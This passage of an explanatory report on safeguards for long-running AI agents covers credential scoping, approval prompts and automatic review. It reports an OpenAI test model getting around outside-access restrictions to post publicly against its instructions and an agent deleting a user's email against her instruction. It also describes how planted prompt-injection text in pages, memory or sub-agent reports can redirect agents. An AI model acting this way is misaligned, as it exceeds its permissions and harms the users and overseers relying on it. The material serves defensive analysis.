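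The fourth case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI was internally testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods. On one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the instructions for the public project it was working on were for participants to post theirs on the project's website. The model got around restrictions on outside access and posted publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

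OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it to a limited group, the company built new tests from the failures it had seen and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. Such a monitor can catch actions that each look acceptable but together lead to something the user wouldn't have approved.

Lost context may have contributed to the public post. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their instructions for longer. But it gives no figures and doesn't say that forgetting caused the post. The model also had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, which is a failure of judgment. A flaw in the sandbox let the model do more than OpenAI intended. What an agent can do therefore depends on mistakes in the software around it as well as on its credentials, and a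 persistent agent has more time to find those mistakes.

In all four cases the agent could do more than its task required, but lost context is the leading explanation only for Yue's inbox. Broad permissions appear in every case partly because an agent that misunderstands its instructions but has narrow permissions seldom makes the news. Even so, preserving every instruction would probably not have saved PocketOS's database.

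### Text from outside in a long run

Agents also read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. Prompt injection occurs when the model wrongly treats text in this material as an instruction. Even an agent that retains all earlier information can then take on a task its user never requested.

A long run makes this more dangerous because the text can stay in the context while the agent gains access to more tools. Suppose an agent reads a web page at step 20, when it can only search the web, and the user connects it to a mailbox at step 400. An instruction planted in the page could do little harm at first, but now it could affect the user's email. A check at step 20 might have considered only the tools the agent had then.

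Compaction might remove the planted text, but it could also make matters worse. If the summary repeats the instruction without recording that it came from a web page, the model may think it came from the user.

Planted text can also outlast the session. Anthropic warns that if it gets into an agent's memory, its project files or the folders where a scheduled agent keeps its progress, the harness reloads it every time the agent starts, and it may take effect weeks later in an unrelated task. Anthropic expects harnesses will more often have to check what they load at the start of a session.

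Sub-agents can reduce this problem or make it worse. A sub-agent that reads untrusted pages can return a few structured facts, so the lead agent never receives the original text. But if the lead agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than it would a web page, it is more likely to follow a planted instruction that gets into the report.

### How often injections succeed

Most attacks on the newest models fail in published tests. In a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, according to Anthropic. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt each one to earlier results, they succeeded 5 to 6% of the time.

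Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from a company called Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and 10 attempts at each. Some of the models ran in auto mode, a setting of Claude Code in which software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports these results:

| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
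| The latest Claude models, on average | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |

If the average covers the same three Claude models with 720 attempts each, 0.09% is two successful attacks out of 2,160. Nearly all the resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves, and the drop from two successes to none is very weak evidence of how much auto mode adds.

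Zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. The limit would be higher if repeated attempts at the same scenario tended to have the same outcome. The attacks were designed to work against Claude Opus 4.7 and were not adapted to the models in the table, and the test left out the protections in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI had updated its automatic review before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have since released newer models.

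Willison (2026) responded in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that he would like more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if something went wrong.

### Which safeguards would have helped in the inbox case

Developers can reduce the risk from both forgotten instructions and planted ones without making the model any more reliable. The simplest way is to narrow a credential's scope, the set of actions it permits. With read-only access, Yue's agent could have drawn up its list but couldn't have deleted anything, even after losing her instruction. After approving the list, she could have deleted the messages herself or given the agent permission to delete them for that one job. Some products offer intermediate scopes. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can have permission to read and change the files in a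 folder but not to delete them.

Narrow scopes can't remove all the risk, because many agents need some dangerous rights to do their jobs. An agent that answers customers, for example, has to be able to send messages. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic also warns that relying on a narrow scope assumes the model can't do much with a limited token, which may stop being true as models improve.

Credentials can also expire quickly, but this alone would have done little for Yue. Her agent was deleting messages within minutes, so even a one-hour token would probably have expired too late. A token she could cancel immediately would have been more useful. Claude Cowork gives its agent a separate token with limited rights for each session, and cancelling it leaves the user's own access intact. If Yue could have cancelled such a token from her phone, she wouldn't have had to run to her computer.

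In a run that lasts for days, a short-lived token will expire many times. If the harness renews it automatically, the short lifetime mainly protects against misuse of tokens left behind, such as the one in PocketOS's files. If the user has to renew it, the run stops at each expiry, but the user gets a regular chance to check what the agent is doing.

A further safeguard is to keep credentials where the model can't reach them. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, the model's code ran in the same place as the credentials, so planted text only had to persuade the model to read them. The service now handles most tools as follows:

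1. The user's tokens go into a secure store outside the sandbox.
2. When the model calls a tool, the request goes to an intermediary program, together with a token that identifies the session.
3. The intermediary fetches the right credential from the store and contacts the outside service.
4. The result comes back to the agent, but the credential doesn't.

For code repositories, the service uses the access token while setting up the sandbox, and the agent can then fetch and submit code without handling the token.

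If an intermediary holds the credential and passes on the agent's requests, the agent can't copy the credential or use it for something else. PocketOS might not have lost its database under this arrangement, since the agent would have found no token in the company's files. It would have made no difference to Yue's inbox, because the intermediary would have passed on the requests to delete messages.

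The tool can also require confirmation, which would have protected Yue's inbox regardless of what the agent had forgotten. She would have to approve a specific list of messages, because a general "yes" could authorise later deletions she hadn't seen. The agent also mustn't be able to confirm on her behalf. Crane suggests sending the request by text message or email, but an emailed request would be useless if the agent could open the user's inbox and reply.

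Finally, a service can make actions reversible. Mail services usually keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a few weeks, so a user can recover from a mass deletion as long as the agent can't empty the trash. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for deletions that customers made through its website, but it deleted data immediately when the request came from software. It now applies the delay to both, according to Tom's Hardware.

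A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If an agent deletes something on Friday evening and works unattended until Monday, a 48-hour window will close before anyone checks. No delay can help once a recipient has read a confidential message.

### How people use approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A run of 5,000 actions could produce hundreds of these requests.

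Many users turn approval prompts off as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they are still supervising the agent, but stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

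That may be true, but people who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten, so the figures don't show that individual users change in this way. Interrupting an agent also works only while somebody is watching, and Yue couldn't stop hers in time even though she was watching.

People seem to supervise complex tasks less than simple ones. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones. One reason may be that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

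### The case for fewer prompts

The best evidence for dropping permission prompts comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the software replaced an ordinary permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught just six commands that auto mode missed.

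The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's results didn't depend on session length. For a long run, the testers' decline matters more than the averages, because human review gets weaker the longer the agent works.

Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous command once in every 10,000 actions. Over 5,000 actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 39% with no review, 35% if the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, and 5% if the reviewer catches 89%. This assumes the catch rates from the experiment hold in real use, which they may not. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone whose own database was at stake.

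Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so people seem more willing to think about one substantial question than about many small ones. For Yue, a single request to approve a list of messages would probably have worked better than a separate prompt for each.

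The alternative to automatic review is often no review at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had created rules that let certain commands run without approval. Automatic review could still be a step backwards where it replaces careful human review.

A comparison from real use provides weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work. The flagged sessions also aren't a random sample, and a model graded the harm.

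Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The evidence also comes from coding, but Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps. It is unclear how well automatic review would handle an instruction like Yue's. Deleting old emails isn't dangerous in itself, and it was wrong here only because she had said to wait. A reviewer that works from the compacted history might have lost that instruction too, so one that keeps the user's original messages would have a better chance of catching the mistake.

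### Whether an agent should have its own identity

When an agent uses its user's credentials, the service usually can't tell the agent from the user. The agent could instead have its own identity, linked to the user's but with separate rights. A mail service could then let Yue delete 500 messages at once but ask for confirmation when her agent tried to do the same. The service's records would also show whether Yue or her agent had acted, and she could revoke the agent's access without losing her own.

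Developers haven't settled how this should work across different companies' products. Anthropic asks whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, with the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mix of the two. It points to a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards institute, and to guidance on adopting agents from six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre.

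With a separate identity for the agent, the service could identify who is making a request, but not what the user told the agent an hour earlier. For the service to enforce an instruction such as "don't delete anything until I say so", the user would have to express it as a permission that software can check.
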